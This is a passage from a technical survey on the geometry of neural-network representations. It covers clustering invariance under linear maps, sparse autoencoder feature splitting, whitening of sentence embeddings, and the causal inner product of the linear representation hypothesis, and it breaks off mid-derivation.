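The evidence on architecture is weaker. Nguyen and Kornblith report that vision transformers form less clear subclass clusters than "similarly performing" ResNets. But their transformer was 81.3% accurate on the 13 natural superclasses, almost 11 points below ResNet-50, so its lower accuracy may partly explain the difference in clustering. Adding batch normalisation to VGG-16 moved the clearest clusters to an earlier layer but did not make them clearer.

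The most serious concern is that a cluster found in one network may be an accident of that training run. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights matched the true subclasses about equally well, but the images they grouped together mostly differed from one network to another. The groupings agreed closely only in late layers of networks trained on arbitrary superclasses.

Nguyen and Kornblith suggest that researchers learn a linear map that separates the subclasses. This could well work, because linear probes and clustering worked best at different layers. A probe can use a low-variance direction if it separates the subclasses, whereas Ward's method gives most weight to high-variance directions. They also cite a study in which subclasses remained recoverable even after neural collapse had drawn each class close to its mean, and a linear map is well suited to stretching such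 small differences. But a map learned from subclass labels has the same weakness as LDA on word pairs, so it would have to reveal subclasses in superclasses that were not used to fit it.

### A class that seems to have no centre

In a small text classifier built as a puzzle for AI safety students, one class seems to have no centre. An encoder turns a short text into 384 numbers, and a five-layer network then predicts eight yes-or-no labels, such as whether the text mentions food or a country. The puzzle concerns the 64-dimensional feature space after the second ReLU.

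Linear probes detect seven of the eight properties almost perfectly there. The exception is "country", for which a linear probe has an AUC of 0.487, no better than guessing. The AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A small nonlinear probe reaches 0.987, so the information is present.

Assigning each text to the nearer of the two class means also fails, with an accuracy of 0.495. This rule is itself a linear classifier, because the points equally far from two means form a hyperplane, so it fails for the same reason as the probe. The result suggests that the two class means lie close together, but it doesn't show that either class is split into several clusters.

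A quadratic classifier that uses eight principal components with their squares and products separates texts that mention a country from those that don't with an AUC of 0.973. The coefficients of its second-degree terms form a symmetric matrix, whose eigenvalues measure how much each direction contributes. One eigenvalue, −8.47, is more than three times the size of the next largest, so one axis contributes much more than any other. Because this eigenvalue is negative, a text far from zero in either direction along that axis probably mentions no country. The axis has a cosine of 0.87 with the direction for "food", and the squared position along the food direction alone gives an AUC of 0.976.

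The network thus uses one axis for two unrelated properties. The sign shows whether a text mentions food, and the distance from zero shows whether it mentions a country. The following hypothetical positions illustrate this.

| | No food | Food |
|---|---|---|
| No country | −3 | +3 |
| Country | −1 | +1 |

The four combinations were about equally common in the data, so both the country texts and the others have a mean near 0. The texts without a country form two groups along this axis, with the country texts between them. They form a single group along a perpendicular axis that carries neither property. K-means will miss the split if we shrink the food axis enough, and will find it first if we stretch the axis enough. The two groups are real, but they reflect the presence or absence of food rather than two ways of leaving out a country.

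In a follow-up experiment, the network had two dimensions reserved for "country", and training penalised any linearly readable information about country in them. The country texts then formed two clumps, with the other texts between them. A linear probe for country had an AUC of 0.519, and a nonlinear one had an AUC of 0.974. Projecting the country texts onto the line that joins the clumps would show two groups, while projecting them onto a perpendicular line would show one. The penalty caused this split, so the clumps need not correspond to two kinds of country text.

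### Which clustering methods survive a linear map

Stretching an axis can change the groups that k-means, Ward's method and clustering by cosine find.

A Gaussian mixture avoids this if each cluster has its own unrestricted covariance matrix. It describes the data as K overlapping Gaussians with weights π_k, means μ_k and covariances C_k. The probability that a point x belongs to cluster k is

R_k(x) = π_k N(x | μ_k, C_k) / Σ_j π_j N(x | μ_j, C_j),

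where N is the Gaussian density. Now multiply every point by an invertible matrix A, and replace each μ_k with Aμ_k and each C_k with AC_kAᵀ. Every density is then smaller by the same factor |det A|, which cancels in the fraction, so all the probabilities stay the same. The likelihood of the whole data set also changes by one fixed factor, whatever means and covariances we try. The best mixture before the map therefore corresponds to the best mixture after it, with the same groups.

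| Method | Changes that never alter its best grouping |
|---|---|
| K-means or Ward's method, fixed number of clusters | Rotations, shifts, uniform rescaling |
| Clustering by cosine, fixed number of clusters | Rotations and uniform rescaling, but not shifts |
| Merging up to a fixed distance | Rotations and shifts |
| Gaussian mixture, diagonal covariances | Shifts, separate rescaling of each coordinate |
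| Gaussian mixture, full covariances | Every invertible affine map |
| K-means after whitening | Every invertible affine map |

If clusters are merged up to a fixed distance, the number of concepts depends on the scale of the activations. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) collected the 100 images that most strongly activated a neuron in the image network Inception V3 and merged them into clusters up to a distance of 15. For one neuron, this gave two concepts, underwater scenes and scuba divers, but a larger threshold gave only one. Doubling all activations, and halving the next weights to compensate, would change the clusters in the same way as halving the threshold. All eight people in their test could pick out the image that did not belong to a concept. This is evidence that each cluster is coherent, but it doesn't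 show whether divers are a separate concept or part of a larger one.

The guarantee for full covariances applies to the best possible fit, but a fitting procedure may stop at a worse one that depends on its starting point. Adding a small multiple of the identity to each covariance destroys the invariance here too. Full covariances also require many parameters, about 2.7 million each in Gemma-2-2B's feature space.

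### Regions with their own directions

A mixture of factor analysers needs far fewer numbers. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used this older statistical method to divide the feature spaces of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B into 1,000 to 32,000 Gaussian regions. Each region has the covariance

C_k = W_kW_kᵀ + Ψ.

The matrix W_k has only ten columns, which span the main directions of variation within the region. Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise that all regions share.

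The method is stable under fewer linear maps than a full Gaussian mixture. After an invertible map A, the first term becomes (AW_k)(AW_k)ᵀ, which still has the required form. The second becomes AΨAᵀ, which is diagonal if A rescales each coordinate separately but generally not if A mixes coordinates. Rescaling each neuron therefore preserves the best fit, but a rotation can change it. The reverse is true of k-means, whose best fit is preserved by rotation but can change when neurons are rescaled separately.

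In practice the fit is even less stable, because Shafran and colleagues take the starting means from k-means. Three ways of choosing the starting means led to final means that were on average 144, 108 and 72 apart, so the choice affects which regions are found.

The regions were still useful. On a benchmark that tests whether an intervention can change one fact in the model, the method scored 85.7 for continents in Gemma, compared with 71.7 for sparse autoencoders and 84.2 for the best supervised method. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, it scored 80.2, compared with 64.9 for sparse autoencoders and 92.0 for the best supervised method. That score fell to 39 when the method could use only the region means, so the variation inside regions matters too. On Llama, the method scored 70.5 on the multiple-choice task, below the 74.3 of plain PCA.

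Moving an activation towards a region's mean also steered generated text towards a concept more effectively than sparse autoencoder features did in most settings, though prompting worked better than either. The paper states that sparse autoencoders always reconstructed activations more accurately than the mixture did, but its table shows the opposite in layer 8 of Llama, where the mixture's error was at most 0.005 and the autoencoder's was 0.023.

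The analyst chooses the number of regions, so it can't be used to count concepts. Several neighbouring regions, such as happiness and surprise, shared the theme "emotions". Of 670 regions examined, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. Each region tended to become narrower as the number of regions increased.

### Feature splitting

Sparse autoencoders can also divide a concept without any change of coordinates. If an analyst trains a larger dictionary on the same activation vectors, one feature of the smaller dictionary may become several more specific ones. Researchers call this feature splitting.

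The training objective can reward such a division even when the concept varies smoothly. Suppose a concept's vectors are spread evenly around a circle, and the autoencoder may use only one direction at a time. With four evenly spaced directions, the best reconstruction leaves 18% of the squared length unexplained. Eight directions reduce this to 5% and sixteen to 1.3%, even though the circle has no natural divisions.

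*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) calls this "tiling" and warns that it may use up dictionary entries that could otherwise represent rarer features. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports three outcomes in experiments on artificial shapes: features may each cover one spot, jointly act as coordinates for the whole shape, or cover overlapping parts of it. Real language models showed the overlapping pattern. For temperature, one feature responded to cold weather and another to extreme heat, at opposite ends of a single curved structure. Goodfire therefore groups features that tend to be active together and studies the shape they span.

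### How input scaling changes the features found

The coordinates also matter, because an autoencoder minimises squared error and so concentrates on directions in which the inputs are large. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, isolated this effect in artificial data. They generated each example from two of 16 known directions in eight dimensions, then trained autoencoders on the data before and after stretching it by an invertible map. They scored the results by matching learned directions to true ones and averaging the cosines between them.

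| Condition number of the map | Average cosine with the true directions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.913 |
| 3 | 0.855 |
| 10 | 0.744 |
| 30 | 0.633 |
| 100 | 0.506 |

Undoing the map before training restored the score to 0.913 in every case. The information was the same throughout, but the autoencoder found different features. At a condition number of 100, the same error counts 10,000 times as much in the most stretched direction as in the least stretched one. This weighting explains only part of the drop in score. In a separate comparison, correcting the error measure alone raised the score from 0.484 to 0.628, while correcting the inputs as well raised it to 0.818.

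The best coordinates in each case were those in which the data were sparse combinations of directions. When Xiao and Wilson generated the sparse directions in the stretched space instead, training there scored 0.836, and removing the stretch lowered the score to 0.482. For a language model, nobody knows in which coordinates the data are sparse.

The effect also occurs in language models, not only in artificial data. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, whitened the activations of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B before training sparse autoencoders on them. For one common design, single features detected labelled concepts more accurately (0.812, up from 0.757), but the autoencoder reconstructed a smaller share of the variance (0.772, down from 0.813). The encoder begins with a linear map that could in principle have absorbed the whitening, so the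 change probably comes from the course of training and from the units in which the sparsity penalty applies. The features became more useful for detection, but the scores do not measure how many of the original features survived.

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, compared autoencoder dictionaries feature by feature. They changed the encoder so that a feature's score depended mainly on the cosine between input and feature, and much less on the input's length. This change is nonlinear, but it raises the same question about which measure to use. At equal reconstruction quality on the language model Qwen3-8B, single-feature accuracy rose from 0.667 to 0.813. Most of the gain came from features that the standard autoencoder had not learned. Many of the standard autoencoder's features that had no counterpart in the modified one responded to long vectors, and were active 22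 times as often on the longest quarter of inputs as on the shortest quarter.

Vector length is a questionable basis for a concept in this model because each layer normalises its input before using it. But the new score did worse on sentiment, so length may carry meaning for some tasks. With either score, a language model judged about a fifth of the features interpretable, so better detection did not make the typical feature easier to explain.

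Even a rotation can matter when the analyst interprets features one at a time. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves that rotating the dictionary of a linear autoencoder with perpendicular directions leaves every reconstruction unchanged. If the columns of W are the directions and Q is any rotation, then (WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WWᵀ, so W and WQ give the same output for every input. A linear probe that uses all the features performs equally well with either dictionary, but a probe restricted to a few features may not. A sparsity penalty usually favours some rotations over others, in which case the preference for particular features comes from the penalty and not from reconstruction quality.

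### Testing a claimed subtype

If an analyst reports that a class contains two subtypes, the first check is to transform the activations, for instance by whitening them or applying several random invertible maps, and cluster again. The groups should contain largely the same inputs each time. A full-covariance mixture model can provide another check if there are considerably more examples than dimensions. Groups that appear only under k-means in the original coordinates are weak evidence of subtypes. If the claim is about how networks in general divide the class, the groups should also appear in networks trained from different initial weights.

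Stable groups can still be parts of one continuous cluster, since a two-component mixture model will split almost any data. The next check is whether the density has two peaks. For two equally large Gaussian groups with the same covariance, the density has two peaks exactly when the means are more than 2 apart in Mahalanobis distance, computed with that shared covariance.

For other shapes, the analyst can choose an axis using half the data and plot a histogram of the other half along that axis, so that a chance pattern in the first half does not count as evidence. One axis is not enough, as the projected ring showed, because it can hide the points that connect the two sides, which a second axis would reveal.

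Finally, the network's output should depend on which group an activation vector is in. To test this, the analyst can move vectors from one group to the corresponding place in the other, run the rest of the network and compare the outputs. As a control, moves of the same Mahalanobis distance within a group should have less effect. It also matters which output changes. In the illustrative positions for the puzzle, moving a text without a country from +3 to −3 would reverse the network's answer about food and leave its answer about countries unchanged. The two groups would then reflect a real distinction in the model, but not two subtypes of "no country".

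## Whitening sentence vectors: better similarity scores, weaker classes

Whitening can show whether clusters depend on the coordinates. Since 2021, researchers have also used it to improve sentence vectors, which search engines and classifiers use to compare texts. A sentence vector is often the average of a language model's activation vectors for the tokens (words or word fragments) in the sentence. For some models, whitening makes the similarity scores between sentence vectors match human judgements of similarity in meaning more closely, but classifiers trained on the whitened vectors are usually less accurate.

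### Why sentence vectors crowd into a cone

Sentence vectors tend to point in similar directions even when the sentences are unrelated. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) measured this in 38 embedding models, which are trained to produce such vectors, by averaging each model's vectors for 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. Nearly all the models give every vector a length of 1, so the average would have a length close to 0 if the vectors pointed equally in all directions and exactly 1 if they all pointed the same way. For multilingual-e5-large-instruct, the length was 0.85.

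The average cosine between two random sentences is the square of this length, here about 0.72, or an angle of 44°. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the least affected model, the length was 0.19 and the average cosine about 0.04. Averaging over ten languages instead of English alone hardly changed the direction in the one model tested, so the cone depends more on the model than on the texts.

Word frequency is one likely cause. To predict a word, a language model multiplies a vector h for the context by a vector w for the word. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, use an approximation for well-trained models:

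h·w ≈ PMI(word, context) + log p(word) + λ.

PMI (pointwise mutual information) measures how much more often the word occurs in this context than its overall frequency would suggest, and λ depends only on the context. The middle term is the same in every context. If "the" makes up 5% of all text and another word one in a million, their scores must differ by about 11 before accounting for context. Unless the model stores this difference in a separate constant for each word, all context vectors need a shared component to produce it, which shifts them towards the same side of the origin.

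Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, calculated the vector that would score each token by the logarithm of its frequency, and suggest that the cone is centred on this vector. They also multiplied sentence vectors by the matrix that a model uses to score its vocabulary. For a passage about interpreting language models, the highest-scoring tokens in Llama-3.1-8B included "the", "a" and a comma.

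A narrow cone alone does not spoil comparisons between sentences. If all vectors have length 1 and share exactly the same component μ, the cosine of any two is ‖μ‖² plus the inner product of their remaining parts. The constant ‖μ‖² raises every cosine equally, so their order stays the same. Similarity tests usually score only this order, so the harm to the scores must come from uneven variation around the centre of the cone.

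Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, found some of this variation in BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Two uses of a verb were on average 14.2 apart if they shared a tense but not a meaning, and 14.9 apart if they shared a meaning but not a tense. After they removed the directions of greatest variance within each cluster of vectors, the pairs that shared a meaning were closer, at 10.3 compared with 10.5. Tense had a similar effect to word length in the difference vectors of the previous section.

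### Gains on sentence similarity

Li and colleagues proposed using an invertible neural network to convert BERT's sentence vectors to an isotropic Gaussian distribution. *WhiteningBERT* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) replaced the network with ordinary whitening, which takes fewer than ten lines of code. Su and colleagues had published the same idea a week earlier.

Huang and colleagues used seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. They made each sentence vector by averaging over a model's first and last layers, then computed the cosine between the two vectors in each pair. They compared the ranking of pairs by cosine with the ranking by human rating, using Spearman's rank correlation (multiplied by 100).

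| Model | Seven collections, before | Seven collections, after | SICK, before | SICK, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.0 | 67.8 | 63.8 | 60.3 |
| RoBERTa | 59.5 | 67.7 | 60.8 | 59.6 |
| DistilBERT | 64.1 | 68.3 | 63.8 | 58.3 |
| LaBSE | 71.6 | 71.7 | 68.4 | 63.3 |

BERT's score on the STS Benchmark rose from 59.1 to 68.7. But the gains were less consistent than the paper's summary suggests, because all four models did worse on SICK, another of the seven collections. LaBSE gained almost nothing overall. Its training had already brought translations of the same sentence close together, so the angles between its vectors probably reflected meaning before whitening. For BERT, the choice of layers mattered even more than whitening, since adding the first layer to the last had already raised its average from 56.0 to 63.0.

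### Losses in classification

Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, tested whether whitening also improves classification. They took sentence vectors from eight models and trained a linear classifier on each of seven data sets, which included film reviews, product reviews and questions sorted by type. They tried five kinds of whitening, which in theory differ only by a rotation, and reached the same overall conclusion with each.

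Whitening lowered average accuracy from 79.5% to 76.3% for BERT and from 81.5% to 66.2% for LLaMA, a much larger language model from Meta. On TREC, the set of questions, LLaMA fell from 90.3% to 60.8%. The paper reports losses for every model on every data set, but its table shows losses in 55 of the 56 combinations and a gain of 0.14 points for a fine-tuned BERT on TREC.

Whitening the same vectors improved the sentence similarity scores of BERT and LLaMA, which had not been fine-tuned to compare sentences, but generally not those of models that had. It also lowered the scores of OpenAI's embedding model. A likely reason is that fine-tuning for similarity directly adjusts the cosines between vectors, so they already reflect how similar the sentences are, and whitening disturbs them.

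Forooghi and colleagues also computed IsoScore, a measure of isotropy that runs from 0 to 1. For LLaMA 2, whitening raised IsoScore from near 0 to almost 1 on one data set, but lowered average classification accuracy across all seven data sets by 15 points. Making a feature space more isotropic therefore does not necessarily make it more useful.

### How whitening dissolves two clusters

The effect on clusters follows from a short calculation. Suppose two equally large classes have means m and −m and the same within-class covariance S. The overall covariance is then Σ = S + mmᵀ. Let d² = mᵀS⁻¹m, so that d is half the Mahalanobis distance between the class means. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of Σ:

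Σ⁻¹ = S⁻¹ − S⁻¹mmᵀS⁻¹/(1 + d²).

Multiplying by mᵀ on the left and m on the right gives

mᵀΣ⁻¹m = d² − d⁴/(1 + d²) = d²/(1 + d²).

The squared distance from each whitened class mean to the origin stays below 1 however far apart the classes were before whitening, because the gap between them is part of the variance that whitening scales to 1. Every direction perpendicular to the line between the whitened means also gets variance 1, whether or not it is related to the classes.

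With 768 dimensions, as in BERT, and d = 3, the squared half-distance between the means is 0.9. The total variance is 768, so the variance within the classes is 767.1. The mean squared distance between two random members of the same class is twice that, about 1,534. For members of different classes, we add the squared distance between the means, 4 × 0.9, to get about 1,538.

The classes may have been obvious clusters before whitening. Suppose their means were at 3 and −3 along one axis, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the standard deviation along each of the other 767 axes was 0.1. The mean squared distances were then about 17 within a class and 53 between classes. Whitening enlarges the other 767 axes until they contribute far more to the distances than the axis that separates the classes. If the classes are Gaussian, a point is then closer to a random member of its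 own class than to a random member of the other class only about 51.5% of the time.

A linear classifier could still separate the classes as well as before. Along the line between the whitened means, each mean is √0.9 from the origin and the standard deviation within each class is √0.1, so the means are still three standard deviations from the midpoint. The best boundary therefore still puts about 0.13% of points on the wrong side. But methods that rely on distances across all dimensions, such as k-means, can fail completely to recover the classes.

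### Why a linear classifier loses accuracy

Whitening with an invertible matrix cannot lower the best possible linear accuracy, so the losses that Forooghi and colleagues measured must arise when the classifier learns its boundary from limited data. With more training examples than dimensions, a linear model that fully minimises its squared error without penalising its weights makes the same predictions with or without whitening. In practice, training often stops early or penalises large weights, and the effect of both depends on the coordinates, which whitening changes.

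Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, analyse a linear model that starts with zero weights and learns by gradient descent. After training time t, the weight along a direction in which the data have variance λ has reached a share

1 − e^(−λt)

of its final value. At t = 1, the share is nearly 100% for λ = 10 but only 1% for λ = 0.01. If the large directions carry the signal and the small ones mostly noise, stopping early filters out the noise. After whitening, λ is 1 in every direction, so the share is 63% for signal and noise alike. A penalty on squared weights also favours directions of high variance, and whitening removes this preference too.

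The problem is worst when the examples do not outnumber the dimensions. In that case, whitening the training and test examples together gives every pair the same inner product. Gradient descent changes the weights only by adding multiples of training vectors, so training shifts the scores of all test examples by the same amount and does not help distinguish them. Wadia and colleagues prove a general version of this for networks with a fully connected first layer. In their experiments on photographs, linear models and small networks trained on such data did no better than chance.

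Small networks trained on whitened photographs were about 20 percentage points less accurate even with ten times as many examples as dimensions, though the researchers expect whitening to have little effect when examples greatly outnumber dimensions.

Applying this explanation to sentence vectors is an inference, because Wadia and colleagues tested images, and Forooghi and colleagues did not vary the amount of training data or the penalty on the weights. The published accuracies still allow a rough check. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost after whitening, with the number of examples per dimension in brackets.

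| Data set | Examples | BERT (768 dimensions) | OpenAI (1,536) | LLaMA (4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 10,664 | 2.2 (13.9) | 5.0 (6.9) | 11.2 (2.6) |
| MPQA | 10,608 | 2.2 (13.8) | 4.5 (6.9) | 10.5 (2.6) |
| SUBJ | 10,002 | 2.0 (13.0) | 3.4 (6.5) | 9.9 (2.4) |
| SST-F | 8,544 | 4.3 (11.1) | 10.8 (5.6) | 11.6 (2.1) |
| TREC | 5,956 | 3.0 (7.8) | 7.4 (3.9) | 29.5 (1.5) |
| CR | 3,777 | 4.0 (4.9) | 9.9 (2.5) | 29.6 (0.9) |
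| MRPC | 1,513 | 5.2 (2.0) | 9.2 (1.0) | 5.1 (0.4) |

Losses mostly grow as the number of examples per dimension falls, both between models and within each one. LLaMA on MR and OpenAI's model on CR have similar ratios and lose similar amounts, although the models differ in size and training. LLaMA's loss on MRPC is small for its ratio because its accuracy was already close to what a classifier would get by always answering "paraphrase". Roughly two thirds of the sentence pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, and LLaMA's accuracy fell to 66.8%. SST-F fits the pattern less well, perhaps because it has five grades of sentiment instead of two, which leaves less room for error.

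CR has fewer examples than LLaMA has dimensions, so if the whitening used every example, the theory predicts accuracy no better than guessing. LLaMA's 60.8% is slightly below the roughly 64% from always choosing the more common label. But a version of LLaMA fine-tuned for sentence similarity reached 72.3%, so some usable information survived. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, whereas Forooghi and colleagues used RMSprop, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each coordinate.

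RMSprop is unlikely to be the main cause, because logistic regression, support vector machines and random forests led to the same overall conclusion. One could test the penalty directly by training a classifier on whitened vectors with a penalty translated from the original coordinates, which should restore the original accuracy if the penalty is responsible. One could also repeat the experiment with many more labelled sentences. As a remedy, Wadia and colleagues suggest regularised whitening, which enlarges the weakest directions less than full whitening does.

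### Are isotropy and clusters incompatible?

Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, offer a more general explanation, that an isotropic feature space cannot contain well-defined clusters. They measure clustering with the silhouette score and isotropy with IsoScore, which depends on the variances V₁, …, V_D along the data's main axes. It is highest when the list of variances is proportional to (1, …, 1), so they aim to maximise the cosine between the two lists:

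(V₁ + … + V_D) / (√D · √(V₁² + … + V_D²)).

The numerator is proportional to the sum of squared distances between all pairs of points. Increasing it requires moving all points apart, including those in the same class, but a high silhouette score requires members of a class to be close together. Mickus and Attieh conclude that both scores can reach their maximum only if no two points share a label. They argue that linear classifiers conflict with isotropy for the same reason, because they work best when each class collapses to a point.

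The argument leaves out the denominator, an omission the paper lists among its limitations, and this changes the conclusion. Multiplying all vectors by 10 makes the numerator 100 times larger without making the data more isotropic, so the numerator alone measures overall spread.

Three equally large classes provide a counterexample. Every member of the first class is at (1, 0), of the second at (−½, √3/2) and of the third at (−½, −√3/2). The variance is ½ along both axes and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the data are perfectly isotropic. The silhouette score is also at its maximum of 1, because the distance within each class is zero. The same holds for any number of equally large classes K if each is a single point at a corner of a regular simplex in K − 1 dimensions, the arrangement that neural collapse produces.

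The conflict is real when there are many more dimensions than classes. The means of K classes span at most K − 1 dimensions, and whitening gives each dimension variance 1, so differences between class means can account for at most K − 1 of the total variance D. If the classes are equally large and K is at most D + 1, the mean squared distance between two vectors is at least 2(D − K + 1) when they share a class and at most 2(D + 1) when they don't.

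| Classes in 768 dimensions | Within a class, at least | Between classes, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,534 | 1,538 |
| 100 | 1,338 | 1,538 |
| 769 | 0 | 1,538 |

The first row is the limit of the two-class calculation as the classes move far apart, and the last row is the simplex case. Whitening obscures a division into two sentiment classes much more than a division into hundreds of topics.

Mickus and Attieh's experiments fall in the range where the conflict is strong. They adjusted sentence or word vectors directly, together with a linear classifier, to reduce classification error. As training progressed, the silhouette score rose and IsoScore fell. The correlation between the two was −0.81 for positive and negative film reviews, −0.88 for logical relations between sentences, −0.95 for parts of speech and −0.98 for broad categories of word meaning. The film reviews have only two classes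 in 384 dimensions, so pulling each class together concentrates the variance along one line.

These correlations are weaker evidence of incompatibility than they appear. Two quantities that change steadily in opposite directions during training will have a strong negative correlation whether or not one limits the other. An experiment with nearly as many classes as dimensions would test the claim better, because both scores could then be high if the classes formed a simplex.

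Mickus and Attieh also suggest that similarity tasks can benefit from isotropy because they require a graded ranking of sentence pairs, and separate clusters would introduce sudden jumps in the cosines.

Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that isotropy and clusters can exist at different scales. They divided the word vectors of three models into clusters and subtracted each cluster's mean. On a measure where 1 is perfectly isotropic, RoBERTa's isotropy rose from 0.000003 to 0.60 with 20 clusters and BERT's from 0.00005 to 0.26, while GPT-2's stayed near zero. Part of the rise is automatic, because subtracting a mean shortens the vectors on average, and the measure increases when vectors become shorter.

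A milder correction than whitening avoided the loss in classification. Rajaee and Pilehvar deleted a few of the strongest directions and left the rest at their original scale, whereas full whitening enlarges the weak ones. BERT's score on the STS Benchmark rose from 47.4 to 65.5, and its average over six classification tasks rose from 61.2 to 62.1. When they chose the directions separately for each cluster, the scores were 66.0 and 63.2.

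### Current embedding models

Ren and colleagues compared mild and strong corrections on five embedding models, using 333 to 462 tasks per model. They estimated the mean direction and the whitening matrix from the same 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. The table shows the change in average score in percentage points.

| Model | Length of the average vector | Mean direction removed | Full whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
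| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.62 | −5.18 |
| snowflake-arctic-embed-m | 0.76 | +0.69 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.23 | −1.79 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | −0.70 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.19 | −0.05 | −0.64 |

Whitening lowered the average for every model. A poorly estimated covariance matrix is unlikely to be the cause, because the sample was far larger than the number of dimensions. The averages combine classification with retrieval and other tasks, so they don't show which tasks got worse. Removing a random direction had almost no effect, so the small gains from removing the mean direction are not simply due to having one fewer dimension.

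In Ren and colleagues' larger comparison of 38 models, removing the mean direction clearly improved classification in 29 and clearly harmed it in none. They had deliberately added models with long average vectors, which tend to benefit most, so the proportion of models that improve would probably be lower among embedding models in general.

Whitening still helps in some settings. *Hierarchical Semantic Retrieval with Cobweb* (2025) reports that whitening improved retrieval with three embedding models in a method that organises documents into a hierarchy. The paper attributes the gain to removing dependencies between coordinates, which suggests that the benefit depends on the search method as well as the vectors.

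Wu and colleagues found that whitening improved even classification. They whitened sentence vectors from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small general language model, and kept only 448 of the 896 dimensions. Scores rose from 63.0 to 67.2 for similarity, from 34.9 to 36.0 for clustering and from 69.2 to 69.6 for classification. The model had not been fine-tuned for sentence comparison, which fits the pattern that Forooghi and colleagues reported for similarity. Dropping half the dimensions may also have helped, because this kind of whitening normally discards the weakest directions instead of enlarging them. Wu and colleagues did not test whitening with all 896 dimensions, so their results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

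Their own method did better on all three tasks without rescaling any direction. It deletes the directions that the model's vocabulary matrix stretches most and least, which contribute most to the scores of frequent tokens. With the same number of dimensions, it scored 69.5 on similarity, 39.2 on clustering and 70.3 on classification. Keeping a random half of the coordinates gave no such improvement.

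The instruction given to a model with the text can also affect how isotropic the vectors are. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, gave embedding models the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts with different instructions. For gte-Qwen2, IsoScore was about 0.078 with instructions for judging similarity, compared with 0.005 for classification and 0.006 for clustering.

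The less isotropic vectors worked very well for classification. A linear classifier averaged 76.3 on five data sets using only the first 2 of gte-Qwen2's 3,584 coordinates, slightly more than the 75.7 it reached with all 1,024 coordinates of an older model, E5-large. Randomly chosen coordinates led to similar conclusions, so the class information probably lies in a few strong directions that affect many coordinates at once. Full whitening would reduce those directions to the same variance as thousands of others.

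## Whitening a language model's vocabulary: are concepts really at right angles?

Whitening usually makes classifiers trained on sentence vectors less accurate, but one theory of language models depends on it. The theory predicts that whitening the vectors for the tokens in a model's vocabulary puts concepts that can vary independently, such as sex and language, at right angles. Experiments do find angles close to 90°, but researchers disagree about whether they come from the model or from the whitening.

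### Why training leaves the angles open

A language model converts the text so far into a context vector λ, and it has an output vector γ(y) for each token y. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) treats a concept as a direction between output vectors. For "male ⇒ female", the step from "king" to "queen" should be parallel to the step from "man" to "woman".

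The model's predictions do not determine the angle between two such directions. For any invertible matrix A and vector β, replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) + β and every λ with (Aᵀ)⁻¹λ leaves the predictions unchanged, because A cancels in the inner products and β adds the same amount to every token's score. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that a quantity that changes under such a replacement describes one set of parameters, not the model's function. Anyone who makes a claim about angles should therefore state which changes of coordinates are allowed.

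Park and colleagues use meaning to choose the inner product. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Sex and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. "English ⇒ French" and "English ⇒ Russian" are not, because a word cannot undergo both changes at once. A causal inner product is any inner product that makes separable concepts orthogonal.

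### From uncorrelated concepts to whitening

Each concept W has an output direction γ_W, such as the step from "king" to "queen". It also has a context direction λ_W, which makes female words more likely when someone adds it to a context vector. Adding λ_W changes the log-odds between two words (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) by the product of λ_W and the difference between their output vectors. If this is to leave a separable concept Z alone, λ_W·γ_Z must be zero. The argument for whitening then has four steps:

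1. Write the unknown inner product of u and v as uᵀMv. Suppose that d mutually separable concepts have output directions that form a basis of the d-dimensional space. Scale each direction to length one under M and make it a column of a matrix G. Since the directions are orthogonal, GᵀMG = I.
2. The vector Mγ_W has an ordinary inner product of zero with every other column of G, so it is the context direction λ_W. The context directions are therefore the columns of MG, which equals (Gᵀ)⁻¹.
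3. Draw a word uniformly from the vocabulary and compute its score λ_W·γ for each concept. Park and colleagues assume that the scores for separable concepts are uncorrelated, because learning that a word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The covariance matrix of the scores, G⁻¹Cov(γ)(Gᵀ)⁻¹, is then diagonal. Inverting it gives Gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ G = D for some diagonal matrix D.
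4. Choose D = I. Then Cov(γ)⁻¹ = (GGᵀ)⁻¹ = M.

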